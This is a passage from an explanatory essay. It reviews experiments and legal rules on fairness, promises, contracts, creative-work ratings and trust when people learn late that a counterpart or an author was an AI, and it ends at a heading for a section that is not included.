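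People who exploited the kind AI reported significantly less guilt than people who exploited a kind human, though guilt was modest even towards humans. Across the trust game and a prisoner's dilemma, Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, and those who had exploited an AI averaged 0.7. But in the trust game, only 18 people exploited a human while 51 exploited an AI, and those who would have felt worst about cheating a human had probably refrained. The averages may understate how much more guilt people expect to feel towards a human.

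Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the two games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. In the trust game, 66% of Japanese participants returned a human's trust and 56% returned an AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. Japanese participants who exploited an AI had an average guilt score of 2.5, far above the Americans' 0.7 and about the same as that of Japanese participants who exploited a human.

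The study can't rule out that people in Japan exploit AIs more than humans, because by the researchers' own calculation it had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of the size they observed. The evidence that the two countries differ is stronger, at least for the trust game. Karpus and colleagues suggest that guilt may restrain Japanese players, but they measured guilt after the choice, so it could be a result of the choice rather than a cause. They collected the Japanese data in the summer of 2021, before most people had talked to a chatbot like ChatGPT, so attitudes in both countries may have changed since.

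None of these experiments measured gratitude. Karpus and colleagues asked about guilt, anger, disappointment, happiness, relief and feeling victorious, and someone can split $2 out of fairness without feeling grateful. But their explanation of the result is relevant to gratitude. They suggest that people see a human's cooperation as a sacrifice, made after weighing selfish and shared interests, and an AI's as simply what someone built it to do. On that view, only the human's cooperation calls for a sacrifice in return.

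If that is right, Ruth should feel she owes less when she learns about Tom, because she had thought he was giving up his evenings for her. If a real Tom had set up an AI to help newcomers with their gardens, he would deserve some thanks for the idea. A company that supplied the advice to get a questionnaire filled in has a weaker claim to her gratitude.

### Fair dealing when a person gets the AI's money

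The simplest reason to treat an AI unfairly is that it has no use for money. The evidence is mixed on whether people treat it fairly when the money goes to a person or institution instead. In a further version of the trust game by Karpus and colleagues, the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas exploited an artificial agent more than a human, even though the agent was acting for a human. In single-round games, the kind of partner made no difference.

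Other results suggest that people do consider the person an AI acts for. Ozkes and Hanaki (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found that people were more willing to give up higher payoffs when an algorithm's earnings benefited a human. In Dvorak and colleagues' trust game, people returned almost as much when ChatGPT decided for a player who kept the money as when the player made the decision.

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, separated two kinds of fairness, offering a decent share and not destroying someone else's. They had 78 people at the University of Osaka bargain over 100 points worth 40 yen each. The first player proposed a split. If the second player refused, they could make a counteroffer, and if that failed, the first player made a final offer. Points lost value with delay, and at the counteroffer stage they were worth 60% of their original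 value to the first player and 40% to the second.

A third of the participants bargained with each other, a third with GPT-5.4, and a third with GPT-5.4 under a rule that its earnings might go to a person. Under this rule, a participant's pay had a 50% chance of depending on what a randomly chosen AI had earned from somebody else.

| Opponent | Human | AI | AI that might earn for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
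| Average opening offer to the opponent | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits, out of 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

People offered an AI less than a human, which fits the lower offers to players labelled AI in the group bargaining game. When a human might benefit, people didn't offer more on average, but they were far less likely to refuse an unfair offer. The AI nearly always offered 40 points, and refusing could never earn people more, because even all 100 points at the next stage would be worth only 40 to them. Refusing therefore punished the AI at their own expense, and people mostly stopped doing it when the punishment might fall on somebody else.

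People seem to have spared the AI's beneficiary as an innocent third party, which is a weaker obligation than dealing fairly with an opponent. They refused unfair offers from humans about as often as those from an AI with no beneficiary, although refusing cost the human money too. The human had chosen the unfair split, whereas the beneficiary had done nothing. Ruth may therefore go easy on Tom if she thinks he merely happens to profit from his agent's hard bargaining, but she has no such reason if she thinks he told it to bargain that way.

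Participants weren't told outright that the points they gave an AI could become another person's pay, so some may not have realised this when making offers. The difference in refusals is also less certain than the published test suggests (p < 0.001). Participants refused 18 offers from the ordinary AI and 3 from the one that might earn for a person, but each group had only 26 people, who each answered several offers, so a few people who refused repeatedly could account for much of the gap.

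Social pressure may also make people fairer to an AI. The 2026 review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* reports that social norms often apply differently to machines, and cites experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced the bias against them. If Ruth expected her gardening group to hear how she divided the seedlings, she might divide them fairly even if the other party was an AI.

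### Keeping a secret that an AI told

Tom asked Ruth not to repeat what he had told her about his divorce. If a company's AI made up the divorce, there is no private life to protect, and she can tell anyone. She may even have a reason to, since other members of the gardening group could be hearing the same story.

If Tom is a real person who had an AI write the message, Ruth's reason for keeping quiet is almost unchanged, because repeating his news would embarrass him just as much as if he had typed it himself. An AI might also have passed on something true about a third person, perhaps Tom's wife. She has an interest in Ruth's silence whatever Ruth thinks of Tom, and she took no part in the deception.

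None of the experiments described here tests whether people keep an AI's secrets, either when they know it is an AI or after they find out. Finding out late may weaken people's willingness to return a favour more than their willingness to keep a secret, because keeping a secret depends on who could be hurt rather than on whether the counterpart was kind.

### Does a promise made under a false belief bind?

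The case for releasing Ruth from her promise starts from the idea that a promise binds her because she chose to give someone a claim on what she will do. But she chose to give that claim to Tom, a kind stranger who doesn't exist, not to a company. The company also caused her mistake, so it would profit from its own deception if it could hold her to the promise.

Someone could reply that Ruth agreed to fill in a questionnaire, and the questionnaire hasn't changed. People constantly make agreements with others they are partly wrong about, and if every such error released them, nobody could rely on anyone's word. If Tom had been a human ten years older than Ruth had pictured, or one who voted for a party she dislikes, she would hardly think she no longer had to fill it in.

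This reply is right about most errors, but it doesn't cover an error that gave someone their reason for promising. Ruth offered to fill in a long questionnaire as a favour to someone who had been kind to her. If that person doesn't exist, she has no reason to do it. If she had agreed to do it for $20, her reason would have been the money, which a company can pay as well as Tom can. It would then matter much less whether Tom was a person.

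Many agreements fall between these two. If Ruth sells something cheaply because the buyer seems nice, she wants the money, but she is also giving a discount to someone she believes is a person. If the buyer turns out to be an AI, it seems fair to let her take back the discount, but harder to justify letting her refuse the sale at full price.

It also matters who caused the false belief. Suppose Tom's agent never claimed to be human, Ruth assumed it was, and Tom has already hired a van to collect what he bought. He relied on her word and did nothing to mislead her, so she has less excuse for backing out. If his agent lied without his knowledge, both of them are in a sense victims. But only he chose to use the agent, so it is more reasonable for him to pay for the van.

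The view that nobody can owe a machine anything would also release Ruth, but not if the AI was acting for a person, because she would then owe that person. The experiments can't show which of these views people hold. Researchers could have people promise a partner to do a dull task and then, before they began, tell some that the partner was an AI and others that the partner was a human who had lied about why the task mattered. If people felt equally released in both cases, the lie would explain why.

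### What contract law adds

Courts already have rules for people who were mistaken about the other party to a contract, and most of those rules leave the contract in force. The clearest ground for cancelling is misrepresentation, a false statement that leads someone to agree. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, a party can cancel if the false statement was either fraudulent or material, it helped induce her to agree, and she was justified in relying on it. A statement is material if it would be likely to sway a reasonable person, or if the speaker knows it would be likely to sway this particular person. English law is broadly similar, but where there was no fraud, a court can award damages instead of letting her cancel.

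Silence doesn't usually count as misrepresentation, though a half-truth can. The Restatement treats silence as a false statement in a few situations, such as when one side knows the other is mistaken about a basic assumption of the deal and good faith requires speaking up. Whether "I am texting a human" is a basic assumption of a sale is open to argument.

A mistake about identity can have a stronger effect in English law, because it can mean there was never a contract. But courts apply this rule narrowly. In *King's Norton Metal v Edridge* (1897), a swindler ordered goods on the letterhead of a firm he had invented. The Court of Appeal held that the seller had meant to deal with whoever wrote the letters, so there was a contract, although the seller could have cancelled it for fraud. The case of an invented "Tom" who writes on behalf of a company looks much the same. If Tom is real, Ruth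 is mistaken only about who typed the messages, not about his identity.

The rule on undisclosed principals supports the same conclusion. An agent can make a binding contract for a principal the other side doesn't know exists. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the other side can cancel if the agent falsely denied acting for anyone else and either the agent or the principal had notice that the other side wouldn't have dealt with that principal. The rule itself applies only to human or corporate agents, since the Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. When an AI texts in Tom's name, the other side knows that Tom is the principal but doesn't know that he is using an AI.

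American statutes confirm that software can take part in making a contract. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 provides that a contract can't be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, provides that an electronic agent and an individual can form a contract. It gives the example of an individual who knows, or has reason to know, that her actions will cause the electronic agent to complete the deal. That describes someone at an online checkout better than someone who thinks she is texting a man called Tom. Neither act makes telling her about the software a condition of a valid contract, so her remedies come mainly from the ordinary rules on misrepresentation and mistake. (Duties to disclose a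 bot are a separate matter.)

### Selling a bicycle to a buyer's AI

Suppose Ruth advertises her old bicycle for $200. After some friendly texts, she and Tom agree that he will buy it for $150 and collect it on Saturday. On Friday, Tom mentions that his AI agent wrote all his messages. Meanwhile, another buyer has offered Ruth $180, so she would like to back out.

If the agent never said it was human, she probably can't back out of the sale. Tom exists, wants the bicycle and will pay the price she agreed to. She assumed he was typing, but nobody told her so. If neither of them had accepted an offer yet, she could have walked away for any reason.

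The case is different if she had asked whether she was talking to a bot and the agent had falsely said it was a person named Tom. Her question is good evidence that the answer mattered to her. She could cancel if the lie helped persuade her to sell, or to accept $150. That is plausible, because people bargain differently with an AI. But if she asked only out of curiosity once the price was settled, the lie didn't affect her decision and she would still have to sell.

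Her case is strongest if the agent said the bicycle was for Tom's daughter to ride to school, she took $50 off for that reason, and he has no daughter. She could cancel even if Tom knew nothing about the story, because a material false statement doesn't have to be fraudulent and the agent's texts would very likely count as his. The AI hardly matters, since she would have the same right if he had typed the story himself.

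Finally, "Tom" might be a company that buys bicycles to resell. The invented name alone probably wouldn't let Ruth cancel the sale. But she could cancel if her advertisement had said "no dealers" and the agent had claimed to be a private buyer.

If she has the right to cancel, she has to do so reasonably soon after learning the truth and return any money she has received. If she hands over the bicycle and Tom sells it to someone who buys it in good faith, she generally can't get it back and has to claim the loss from Tom. These answers are based on applying old rules to new facts, and a court could decide some of them differently.

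If the agent said nothing false but Ruth lowered her price because Tom seemed friendly, she would probably be legally bound to the $150 price. Morally, though, she could still reasonably tell Tom that she took $50 off because of messages he didn't write, and ask whether he would pay more.

### What the party that hid the AI owes

The other side first owes Ruth an explanation, because she can't work out what she still owes until she knows what happened. The explanation should cover who was behind the AI, whether anyone read her messages, what happened to those messages and which of the AI's statements were true. She needs to know the last of these to decide whether to keep the secret about the divorce, since it may not belong to a real person.

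The explanation and any apology should come from the person or company that used the AI. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* notes that delegating to machines can make dishonesty easier, because an AI may carry out instructions that a human go-between would refuse. It would be easier still if the person delegating could also leave the blame with the AI. Tom could owe Ruth an apology whether or not it would restore any trust.

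She should also have a chance to withdraw. The American Psychological Association's ethics code already requires researchers who deceive participants to explain the deception as early as feasible and to let them withdraw their data. A company could likewise release Ruth from the questionnaire, delete what she wrote about her mother and ask her again whether she wants to take part. Tom could offer to call off the bicycle sale before Saturday. If she still goes ahead, he has her agreement on honest terms, which serves him better than a promise she resents.

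Fewer people may accept such an offer than companies fear. When Salvi and colleagues let people give up a book after revealing its sponsorship, most of those who had wanted it kept it. But only a book or a dollar was at stake, and people learned of a hidden sales motive, not a hidden AI. None of the experiments described here measured what people think they are owed after learning that a counterpart was an AI, or whether a real chance to withdraw makes them more willing to keep their side of the agreement.

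Ruth can take back her data and her discount, but she can't get back the evenings she spent writing to Tom. The company can only admit that it had no right to that time on those terms.

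## What happens when a work turns out to have been made by AI?

People tend to think less of a story, picture or song when they believe that an AI made it. One of Tom's messages was a short poem about Ruth's garden. She liked it last week, but may think less of it now that she knows Tom was an AI, even though the words are the same.

Most of the evidence again comes from label studies, though a few researchers have collected ratings before and after revealing that a work was made by AI. Some public cases also show what juries and audiences did when this became known.

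### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, reports sixteen experiments run between March 2023 and June 2024 with 27,491 participants. Typically, each participant read a short piece by ChatGPT and was told that its author was either an AI or a person, such as "a participant in a prior study". Participants then rated how creative, good and enjoyable the piece was or, in later experiments, how appealing it was.

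The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. A story that would score 5.0 with a human author would score about 4.7 with the AI label. Raj and colleagues spent most of the series trying to make this small drop larger or smaller, with little success.

| What the researchers varied | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narrator | No consistent change |
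| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the next |
| Judging a piece as art or for its objective quality | No clear change |
| Reading first about AI's emotional or intellectual abilities | No clear change |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture | Larger in one experiment, but not in later ones |
| Saying that a person had used the AI as a tool | Penalty remained |
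| Using prize-winning human stories instead of ChatGPT's | Penalty remained |

With this many comparisons, a few will appear to show an effect by chance. Raj and colleagues repeated the promising ones, and the effects of alien characters and of a humanised AI did not replicate.

Raj and colleagues also gave 1,572 readers five winning stories from a *Writer's Digest* competition from 2018 to 2022, which were almost certainly written without AI. The AI label lowered the appeal of these stories too, so it was not merely helping readers notice that ChatGPT's stories were mediocre.

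It is less clear whether the penalty changes what people do. In one experiment, readers could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece, and the label didn't significantly change how many did. But the plain AI label didn't significantly lower the story's appeal in that experiment either, so this is weak evidence that the penalty affects only ratings.

A smaller experiment is consistent with the series, although the difference it found could be due to chance. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 Americans read one of two 200-word stories by Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. Across four ratings, the stories averaged 4.72 out of 7 with a human byline and 4.52 with an AI byline, a drop of about 4%. The 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.6 points, which easily includes a penalty of 6.2%, or about 0.3 points.

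The unlabelled stories are more relevant here, because people who find out late have often seen no claim about the author. These stories averaged 4.37, no higher than the stories with an AI byline. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners liked music more when it was labelled as coming from a soundtrack (3.15) than when it was labelled as AI (2.87), but unlabelled music scored 2.89. In both studies, then, an AI label did not lower ratings compared with no label. If that holds more widely, much of the gap in label studies comes from people rating work higher when it carries a human name, and a late reveal should lower ratings most when the work had been credited to a human.

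### Earlier findings on poems and partial help

An early experiment suggested that the penalty depends on how personal a work is. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, gave 1,342 people a ChatGPT poem about regret, memory or impermanence and credited it to ChatGPT or to "a poet". Each poem had almost identical first-person and third-person versions. The AI label lowered ratings overall (d between 0.14 and 0.18), and most of the drop came from the first-person poems. This makes intuitive sense, because readers may take "I regret" in a poem to express a real person's feeling.

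The result has not held up well. In 2023, the difference between the two versions was significant for enjoyment (p = 0.038) but not for creativity or quality. The researchers later included this experiment as the first of the sixteen, so the two publications aren't independent evidence. When they tried again with stories and 2,753 new readers, enjoyment fell slightly more for the first-person versions, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.060), and there was no sign of a difference for creativity or quality. Tom's poem may have been especially vulnerable because it was personal, but the experiments don't establish that.

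Another early question was whether a little help from AI lowers ratings less than a lot. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) had 407 people write essays or stories alone, with ChatGPT as an editor, or by directing and revising a ChatGPT draft. Another 786 people then rated the results, about half of whom knew how each piece had been written. Knowing that ChatGPT had produced the draft clearly lowered quality ratings for both essays and stories, while knowing that someone had written alone made no difference.

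Disclosing AI help slightly lowered ratings and also made raters disagree more about the same piece. Raters who were confident in their own writing tended to lower their ratings more. Disclosure also reduced the share of top-ranked essays that had ChatGPT drafts, but it did not do so for stories.

Raj and colleagues have since found that crediting a human alongside the AI does little to reduce the penalty. For the prize-winning stories, crediting an AI alone lowered appeal by 0.393 points, and crediting a person who had used an AI lowered it by 0.390. This may be compatible with Li and colleagues' result. Li and colleagues told raters exactly what ChatGPT had done, whereas these readers learned only that the writer had used an AI model, and may have assumed that it did most of the writing. If so, readers penalize an author more for a vague disclosure than for a precise one, at least when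 the AI did little.

### Judging a work blind and then learning its origin

An experiment by Popescu and colleagues, *From Code to Canvas* (2026), is closer to Ruth's situation than a label study is. People rated an image without knowing who had made it, then rated it lower after learning that an AI had. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, cite this result as evidence that AI authorship still matters after a blind first impression.

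Jia, Zhang and Li (2026) used a similar procedure in *Detecting Metadata-Conditioned Response Drift in AI-Generated Visual Information Systems*. In their study, 92 people rated four AI-generated images blind, then rated them again with two labelled as human work and two as AI work. Ratings rose for the images labelled human and fell for those labelled AI, so people weren't simply becoming bored or harsher the second time.

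However, each image had the same label for every participant. If the two "AI" images scored unusually well in the blind round by chance, their ratings might have fallen even without the label. Swapping the labels for half of the participants would have ruled this out. Jia and colleagues therefore present the result as a test of their method for detecting changes in ratings, rather than as a clean measure of the label's effect.

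The before-and-after experiment by Nakano and colleagues included a passage from a novel, some science fiction and a prose poem. Readers rated the author rather than the work, and their ratings of the author's competence fell less for creative pieces than for factual descriptions. As the AI's supposed share of the writing rose, ratings of how caring the author was also fell only about half as steeply for creative writing as for factual writing.

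Readers' comments also suggest that people care more about effort in creative writing and more about sincerity in personal messages. For creative writing, 24 comments complained about a lack of effort and 8 about lost warmth or sincerity. For personal messages such as thank-you letters, 10 complained about effort and 22 about sincerity. Tom's poem was both creative writing and a kindness, so it needed both effort and sincerity.

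Some readers also began to find fault with the writing. After the reveal, 27 comments on the creative pieces described the style as mechanical, unnatural or something similar. These readers had just read the same sentences, and an AI had written all of them, including the ones they now believed were human. One reader decided that the sentences highlighted as AI work had saved a story from being shallow, although the researchers had chosen those sentences at random. Learning that an AI was involved can evidently raise or lower a reader's opinion of a work, though here readers were reassessing a text rather than a relationship.

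Authorship labels can have the same effect without a reveal. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, had 556 people judge passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions generated by GPT-4, with no labels, true labels or false labels. Participants favoured whatever was labelled as human-written, and they could count the same feature for or against a passage depending on who they thought had written it.

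### Why the best-loved works may have the most to lose

When people aren't told who made a work, they tend to credit humans with the works they like. Chen and colleagues found this in responses to a 2024 online test, in which a blogger showed readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked which ones a human had made. Readers then named their favourite picture. They had judged their own favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while other readers judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time.

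Chen and colleagues found that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. This estimate accounts for some people being more inclined to judge any picture human-made, and for some pictures looking more human-made to everyone. The link was positive for all 50 pictures and about equally strong for AI-made and human-made favourites. AI-made pictures were slightly over-represented among the favourites, so being a favourite was a poor guide to whether a human had made the picture.

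Learning later that a work was made by AI could lower people's opinion of it most when they loved it. Among people whose favourite picture was AI-made, 68% believed a human had made it, compared with 46% of everyone else who judged those pictures. More of the people who loved a picture would therefore be surprised. Their opinion also has further to fall, and part of it may depend on the false belief that a human made the picture.

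People who dislike AI art would be the most unpleasantly surprised to learn that AI made their favourite work. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% still chose an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those who did thought a human had made it. Among those with the highest opinion, 60% chose an AI-made favourite, but only 56% of those who did thought a human had made it.

A poetry experiment by Porter and Machery, which Chen and colleagues reanalysed, allows a rough estimate of the extra cost. The 230 readers rated ten poems and then guessed who had written each one. For every additional point on a 7-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess a human. In other groups, readers who were told that a named poet had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than readers who were told it was an AI. Suppose that a reveal takes those 0.81 points from everyone who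 had believed in a human poet and nothing from anyone else. Then the average loss for a poem rated 6 exceeds the loss for a poem rated 3 by

3 × 0.115 × 0.81 ≈ 0.28 points

That is about a third of the label effect. The figure is only illustrative, because the human label also included a poet's name, such as Shakespeare's, and the poet's fame presumably raised the ratings.

The argument also depends on whether people enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, or think a human made it because they enjoy it. In the first case, learning that AI made the picture should take away some of the enjoyment. In the second, people might enjoy it as much as before and conclude that AI can make pictures they love. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) leaves the same question open for Czech poems, which readers liked much better when they thought a human had written them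 (2.3 against 1.0), regardless of who actually had.

Explicit labels show that beliefs influence enjoyment, so people should lose at least some enjoyment of a work when they learn that AI made it. To measure this loss, researchers would need to reveal the origin of people's favourites and of works they felt indifferent about. They would also need a group that rated everything twice without learning the origins, because works that someone rates exceptionally high the first time tend to score lower the second time anyway.

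### A photograph, a novel and a band

Public cases involve real reputations, but each is a single, heavily publicised event. In 2023, the German artist Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with a portrait of two women, then refused the prize. He said he had made the picture with AI and entered it to find out whether competitions were prepared for such images. The organisers replied that he had told them about some use of AI before they announced the result. But they objected to what he now described as a deliberate attempt to mislead them, and removed the picture from their exhibition.

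The Japanese novelist Rie Kudan had a gentler reception. In January 2024, she won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's leading literary awards, for *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, and then said that about 5% of the book came word for word from ChatGPT. She kept the prize, and a member of the jury publicly defended the book. Kudan later explained that she had used the generated text for the replies of a chatbot in the novel.

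The Velvet Sundown, a rock band, appeared on Spotify in June 2025. Its page named four members and gave no sign that they weren't real. Listeners and journalists grew suspicious, the streaming service Deezer flagged the songs as AI-generated, and in early July the band's page began to describe it as a "synthetic music project". Its monthly Spotify audience passed a million around the same time.

That figure doesn't show that fans were indifferent. Many of the million probably came because of the news, to hear what an AI band sounded like, and their arrival could have masked the loss of earlier fans. Listeners also had little at stake, since the songs came with a subscription they already paid for and they could stop listening without telling anyone.

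The prize organisers had to say publicly whether the work still qualified. Both decisions seem to have depended less on the use of AI than on whether the winner could still honestly claim the achievement. Kudan had written nearly all of her novel and had a literary reason for using AI for the rest. Eldagsen himself argued that his picture wasn't a photograph and shouldn't compete with photographs.

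### Lost effort, lost expression or a false claim?

One explanation for the penalty is that people value effort. Todasco and Cesare asked readers how long the author had spent on the 200-word story. The typical estimate was 148 minutes with a human byline, 75 minutes with no byline and 6 minutes with an AI byline. A reader who learns only afterwards that an AI wrote the story might therefore cut her estimate by more than 90%. Readers who thought the story had taken longer also enjoyed it more (r = 0.37 among those who saw the AI byline).

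That correlation could arise because people assume that a story they enjoyed took a long time to write. Experiments that change how much effort people see are more convincing. *Humans versus AI* describes one by Chamberlain and colleagues in which people were less biased against AI art after watching videos of robots physically producing it. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people rated 28 images under randomly assigned labels. The AI label most reduced ratings of how expensive and how skilful an image was, and both judgments are closely tied to the work of making something.

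Effort can't be the whole explanation, though. A story that a person wrote with AI presumably took more human work than one an AI wrote alone, but readers in the sixteen experiments penalised both equally. People also admire photographs that took a fraction of a second, although they may be thinking of the years the photographer spent learning.

A second explanation is that people want a work to express somebody's thoughts or feelings. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* found that perceived authenticity statistically accounted for the penalty in every experiment that measured it. This is the most consistent result about causes in the series, but readers may have meant different things by "authentic". Some may have called a story inauthentic because it expressed nobody's feelings, and others merely because they had just read that an AI wrote it. The penalty for first-person writing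 was also smaller than we would expect if self-expression were decisive.

A false claim of authorship can't explain the penalty in these experiments, because readers saw the AI label before reading. But it could add to the penalty when the true author is revealed late, whether that author is an AI or a human. Roberta's note lost almost as much authenticity when the hidden author was a florist as when it was ChatGPT, and late notices lowered the credibility of the news articles in Long's experiment.

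The last explanation is that people hate being fooled. Someone who has told her friends that a song made her cry may feel foolish on learning that nobody sang it, especially if she has always said that AI music is soulless. This would fit the finding that many critics of AI art chose an AI-made favourite. But it is mostly conjecture, because researchers have rarely asked people about embarrassment after a reveal. Raj and colleagues tested a related idea, that AI authors threaten people's sense of identity, in two of the sixteen experiments, and it did not explain the penalty.

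The first two explanations probably both contribute to the ordinary label effect, since both apply to readers who were never misled. The other two can also contribute when the reveal comes late. Researchers could separate the explanations by giving people stories to read and later revealing that an AI wrote some that had a false human byline, an AI wrote some that had no byline, and a human ghostwriter wrote others.

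### Does the reader of a novel have a counterpart?

A negotiator deals directly with her counterpart, who answers her offers with his own and can take advantage of her if she trusts him too much. A reader has no such exchange with a novelist, who finished the book before she opened it and will never know that she did. She owes the author nothing beyond the price and can stop reading whenever she likes. If she learns that AI wrote the book, she might ask the bookshop for a refund, but she has no past conversation with the author to reinterpret.

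On this view, the author is hardly a counterpart, and Ruth should judge a novel by its words. Readers already accept pen names, and few would throw away a favourite thriller on learning that its author, billed as a retired detective, was really an accountant, because the discovery wouldn't change what they had enjoyed.

The philosopher Denis Dutton argued that every work of art is partly a performance, a person's achievement under particular conditions, and that a forgery misrepresents the achievement even if it looks perfect. By the same reasoning, a reader who admires how a novelist kept twenty characters in play is admiring what a person did. If an AI wrote the novel, she is mistaken about that, even if she never met the supposed author. But the novelist is more like an athlete she watches than someone she bargains with. Learning that a runner had used a motorcycle in a race would spoil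 her admiration, but the runner would not have broken a promise to her personally.

Some kinds of writing, such as memoir, bring readers into a closer relationship with the author. A memoirist claims to have lived through the events she describes, and readers may rely on that claim when deciding how to cope with their own illness or divorce. If an AI invented the illness, those readers didn't get the real experience they were relying on, and better writing couldn't make up for that. Readers may also write to an author or support one with monthly payments online, which makes the relationship an exchange in the ordinary sense.

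Tom's poem is at the far end of this range. He wrote it for Ruth alone, about her garden, during a conversation, and she answered it. If she had found the same lines in an anthology, she might still like them after learning that they came from an AI. But because the poem was a message from Tom, it also led her to believe that someone had been thinking about her garden, and enjoying the lines again wouldn't make that belief true.

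## How far does the loss of trust spread, and can it be repaired?

Ruth may come to distrust people besides Tom. These could include employees of the company that ran him, some of whom presumably knew he was an AI. They could also include the other members of the gardening group where he found her, who send her friendly messages and are nearly all real people who have done nothing wrong. Most research on how far distrust spreads uses imagined companies and messages, but there is one large real case of late disclosure. In April 2025, members of an online forum learned that AI accounts had been arguing with them for months.

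### The company and the people who work there

In 2023, *Scientific Reports* published four experiments on companies that hide their chatbots. In the experiment on customers, 155 people read about an organisation with a phone chatbot that callers couldn't tell from a human. Some read that the organisation would tell callers about the chatbot, others read that it wouldn't, and a comparison group wasn't told whether it would.

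Ethics ratings for the secretive organisation were lower than in the comparison group (p = 0.023), but trust was not significantly lower (p = 0.156). People most trusted the organisation that told its callers about the chatbot. The upfront notice in the CDC experiment didn't raise trust, perhaps because it also revealed that an AI was involved. In this study everyone already knew about the chatbot, so disclosing it could only make the organisation look better.

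This is weak evidence that secrecy leaves trust intact. People in the comparison group had just read that the chatbot sounded human, and many may have assumed that the organisation would not disclose that it was a chatbot. Participants also never called the organisation and were not deceived themselves. The researchers suggest that customers who experienced the deception first-hand might react more strongly.

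Employees reacted more clearly. The researchers had 178 full-time workers play an employee of SPARK, a fictional financial products company. Each received a message from a supervisor, who told some of them to disclose the chatbot to customers, told others to hide it, and gave the rest no instruction. Those told to hide it trusted SPARK less than both other groups did, and they were more likely to say that they would leave for another company. Their odds of saying so were about ten times those of employees told to disclose it. For example, if 10% of the employees told to disclose the chatbot said they would leave, about 53% of those told to hide it would say the same.

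The comparison with employees who got no instruction is less certain. The published odds ratio is 5.1 with p < 0.001, but the test statistic beside it (3.43) would normally give a p of about 0.06, so one of these figures is probably wrong. Leaving an imaginary company also involves no loss of income, while real employees need their pay to cover expenses such as rent. And the supervisor was unusually blunt in saying that the senior manager wanted customers to think they were talking to a human. Real employees may get a vaguer instruction.

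Still, a company can keep its chatbot secret only as long as its staff do, and having to keep the secret seems to make them want to leave, which raises the odds of discovery.

Employees who do leave a secretive company may find it harder to get hired elsewhere, and may be offered less pay. In another of the experiments, 104 workers playing a manager judged a job candidate whose last employer had either always or never told customers about its chatbot. They could offer the candidate up to £5, and on average they offered £2.11 to the one from the open company and £0.71 to the one from the secretive company. Fifty professional recruiters in China offered 6,363 yuan a month to the candidate from the open company and 5,300 to the other, about 17% less. They were also less likely to hire the candidate from the secretive company (odds ratio 0.27). For example, if they hired half of all candidates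 from the open company, they would hire about 21% of those from the secretive one.

The researchers call this moral spillover, meaning that a company's conduct damages the reputation of people who worked there. But according to the candidate's profile, employees of the secretive company deceived customers, so recruiters had some reason to think that she had personally misled people. A better test of spillover would use a candidate who had worked in the company's warehouse. Recruiters also couldn't hold interviews, where an honest candidate might have explained why she left.

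### Suspicion of people who used no AI

People can also come to distrust others who have no connection to the company. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), 219 pairs of people discussed a policy issue for about seven minutes in a messaging app. The researchers randomly gave some participants "smart replies", short AI-suggested responses they could choose to send. Participants could not see whether their partner had them. Afterwards, they read an explanation of smart replies, guessed how often their partner had used them, and rated the partner.

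The more people thought their partner had used smart replies, the less cooperative they found the partner and the less close they felt, regardless of how often the partner had actually used them. They also guessed poorly. The correlation between guessed and actual use was 0.22, so actual use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in guesses. Someone who typed every word could therefore easily be suspected as much as someone who used smart replies.

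Hohenstein and colleagues acknowledge that this result is only a correlation. As with the people who suspected that an AI had written their comforting replies, a cold impression may have come before the suspicion. Their evidence about actual use is stronger, because they randomly assigned who had smart replies available. Partners who used more smart replies came across as more cooperative and closer, probably because the suggestions were so positive.

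*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a related finding, the "Replicant Effect". When readers believe that a set of texts mixes AI-written and human-written ones, they distrust those they take to be AI-written. The original research used profiles of hosts on the rental site Airbnb. In such a mixture, a host who writes stiffly can lose readers' trust even if she wrote her profile herself. Once Ruth knows about Tom, she sees the gardening group as this kind of mixture.

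Some people learn that others suspected them of being AI. *RealityTest* (2026) lists a Reddit thread by a user of the dating app Bumble who says a woman took them for an AI bot and stopped replying. Others are openly accused. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) cites an analysis of Twitter by Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, who found that people increasingly call others bots to discredit and dehumanise them in political discussions. These accusers may make the charge because it is hard to disprove, even if they don't suspect a bot.

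### How often people suspect an AI

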